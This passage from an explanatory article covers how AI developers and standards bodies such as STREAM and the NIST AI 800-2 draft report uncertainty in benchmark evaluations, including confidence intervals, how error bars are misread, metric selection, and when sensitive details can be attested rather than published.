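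None of the reports gave concrete falsification conditions. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but did not explain how results on several benchmarks would combine to change its conclusion. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" for internal use. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, which is harder to specify in advance. They suggest that companies publish a non-binding, indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk than expected. A company could still change its mind, but readers would see that it had and could ask why.

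The comparison is limited because all three researchers had helped to write the standard, and the companies wrote their reports before it existed. Three reports from one spring are also too few to describe the industry, and Reed and colleagues thought that reports were becoming more detailed. Reporting of uncertainty was still incomplete a year later, when Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5's virology scores without intervals in the text.

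### What NIST's draft guidance asks for

Government guidance on statistical reporting is less specific than STREAM but applies to more subjects. NIST announced a draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The voluntary guidance covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

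Three practices in the NIST AI 800-2 draft concern the last stage. Practice 3.1 covers statistical analysis. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reports that the draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft identifies two additive sources of variation, the randomness of a model's responses and the choice of test questions. It also warns that the analysis may not account for the prompt format or the conditions in which an agent works, and that these may introduce random or systematic variation. Under Practice 3.2, evaluators should consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals. The practice also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Under Practice 3.3, evaluators should qualify their claims.

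An evaluator who followed the draft on the invented test could report an interval based on the 1.51 points from sampling and mention the test settings in words. That would be better than a bare score, but it would leave out the components for the topic mix and the autograder, which together account for about 30% of the variance.

Researchers at Princeton University want reports to include the variation between runs for each task, the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. They tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had improved only slightly. They also found that errors in a benchmark's answer key had distorted measures of whether agents can predict their own failures, because the errors made agents that were confident and right look overconfident.

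NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026. *Best Practice* (2026), issued in July by government bodies from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AI 800-2 and links to the draft. A list of NIST announcements includes no final version, though this is weak evidence because the list also omits the January draft.

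The International Network document doesn't cover the interpretation of results or tests of safeguards, so it doesn't help with a pass/fail gate like the one in the invented example. It does recommend checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample, and recording every change to the prompts or scoring rubric along with its effect on the results. Readers could use that record to see whether an evaluator had adjusted the test until the score looked right.

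A further NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers studies of how much AI helps people perform a task and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which NIST says US agencies now write in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

### Faults in presenting error bars

An unlabeled error bar can mean several things. Suppose the hypothetical developer published a chart showing 2.98% with an unexplained bar of 1.86 points either side. The bar is one standard uncertainty, so the probability of meeting the gate is about 86%. A reader who took it for a 95% interval would calculate about 98% and wrongly conclude that the model had passed the 95% rule.

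Readers can often tell from the number of questions whether an error bar shows a standard error or a 95% interval. With 200 unrelated questions, one response to each and a score of 50%, a 95% interval extends about 6.9 points either side. If the bar extends only 3.5 points, it is probably a standard error, which contains the true value only about 68% of the time. A bar can also be legitimately narrower because the tester took several responses to each question and limited the claim to those specific questions, but the tester should then explain this in the report.

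A report that compares two models should give an interval for the difference, because readers also tend to mistake overlapping intervals for proof that the models do not differ. Ignoring topics, the separate 95% intervals for the invented model and its earlier version run from 1.7% to 5.3% and from 4.1% to 8.9%. These overlap, yet the paired interval for the difference excludes zero. Even for two unrelated tests with intervals of equal width, the difference is significant once the estimates are about 1.4 half-widths apart, but the intervals overlap until the estimates are 2 half-widths apart.

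Presenting the spread over repeated runs as the total uncertainty can make a result look far more certain than it is. In the invented test, repeated runs with the same settings had a standard deviation of 0.50 points, so the average of ten runs would have a 95% interval of only about ±0.3 points. The 5% gate would be far outside that interval, but the full budget gives an expanded uncertainty of 3.72 points. The usual sign of this mistake is a caption that gives the number of runs but not the number of questions.

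The last fault is choosing the metric after seeing the result, which the error bar does not reveal. The fictional model in STREAM scored 47.3% on average and 68.8% in its best run. If a score below 60% ruled out a capability, the average would rule it out but the best run would not. Under the standard, developers should justify their choice of summary statistic and disclose any departure from the benchmark's recommended method.

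The format of the questions can matter as much. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test when models had to pick one correct answer. When SecureBio, which helped create the test, later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published that method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI was not choosing the more convenient format, but a developer that had both results could benefit from publishing only one. Readers can check whether the developer has changed the metric or format since its previous report, and ask for the plan it wrote before the test.

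### What full reporting costs

Developers often write model reports under commercial deadlines, with several teams and outside testers contributing at once. McCaslin and colleagues argue that a checklist may save time in these conditions. In the sample answers they wrote, a few sentences were enough for many criteria. They also provide a three-page template and suggest that outside testers fill in the parts they know best.

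Measuring the uncertainty takes much longer than reporting it. The hypothetical uncertainty budget required 600 human labels for the autograder and 40,000 responses to estimate the effect of the settings. A developer can do some of this work on an earlier model before the new model is ready, though the autograder's error rates may differ between the two. If there is no time to measure a component, the developer can list it as unmeasured.

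Some details are too dangerous to publish. A sample question about modifying a pathogen or an account of how testers bypassed a safeguard could help an attacker. STREAM lets developers omit such details without losing credit if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the model report. Developers can also publish a question with the sensitive words removed.

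Attestation is weaker than publication because outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. They have to trust the attesting body's competence and its independence from the developer. The statement should specify what the body saw and what it checked, because "The institute reviewed our evaluation" could mean that someone recalculated the interval or read a summary.

Secrecy is also a poor reason for omitting the uncertainty, because the number of questions, the interval and the decision rule do not help anyone make a weapon. Results by topic are riskier to publish. If two topics accounted for all 14 harmful responses, naming them would help attackers choose what to try. The developer could publish the standard error adjusted for topics and give the topic names only to the regulator.

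A wide interval may also mislead readers who don't work with statistics into thinking that a developer who reports 0.5% to 7.6% knows less than a competitor who reports 3.5%, when the competitor may not have calculated an interval. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) argues that the draft overlooks non-technical readers, who may not understand confidence intervals but increasingly rely on evaluation results for certification, regulation and insurance.

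Leaving out the interval would hide the uncertainty from readers. A developer can first state the result in words, such as, "The model probably meets the limit, but there is about a one in eight chance that it does not, and our rule allows one in twenty." The interval and uncertainty budget can follow for readers who want to check them. A company that is alone in publishing a wide interval would still be at a commercial disadvantage, which a regulator could remove by requiring the same statement from every developer.
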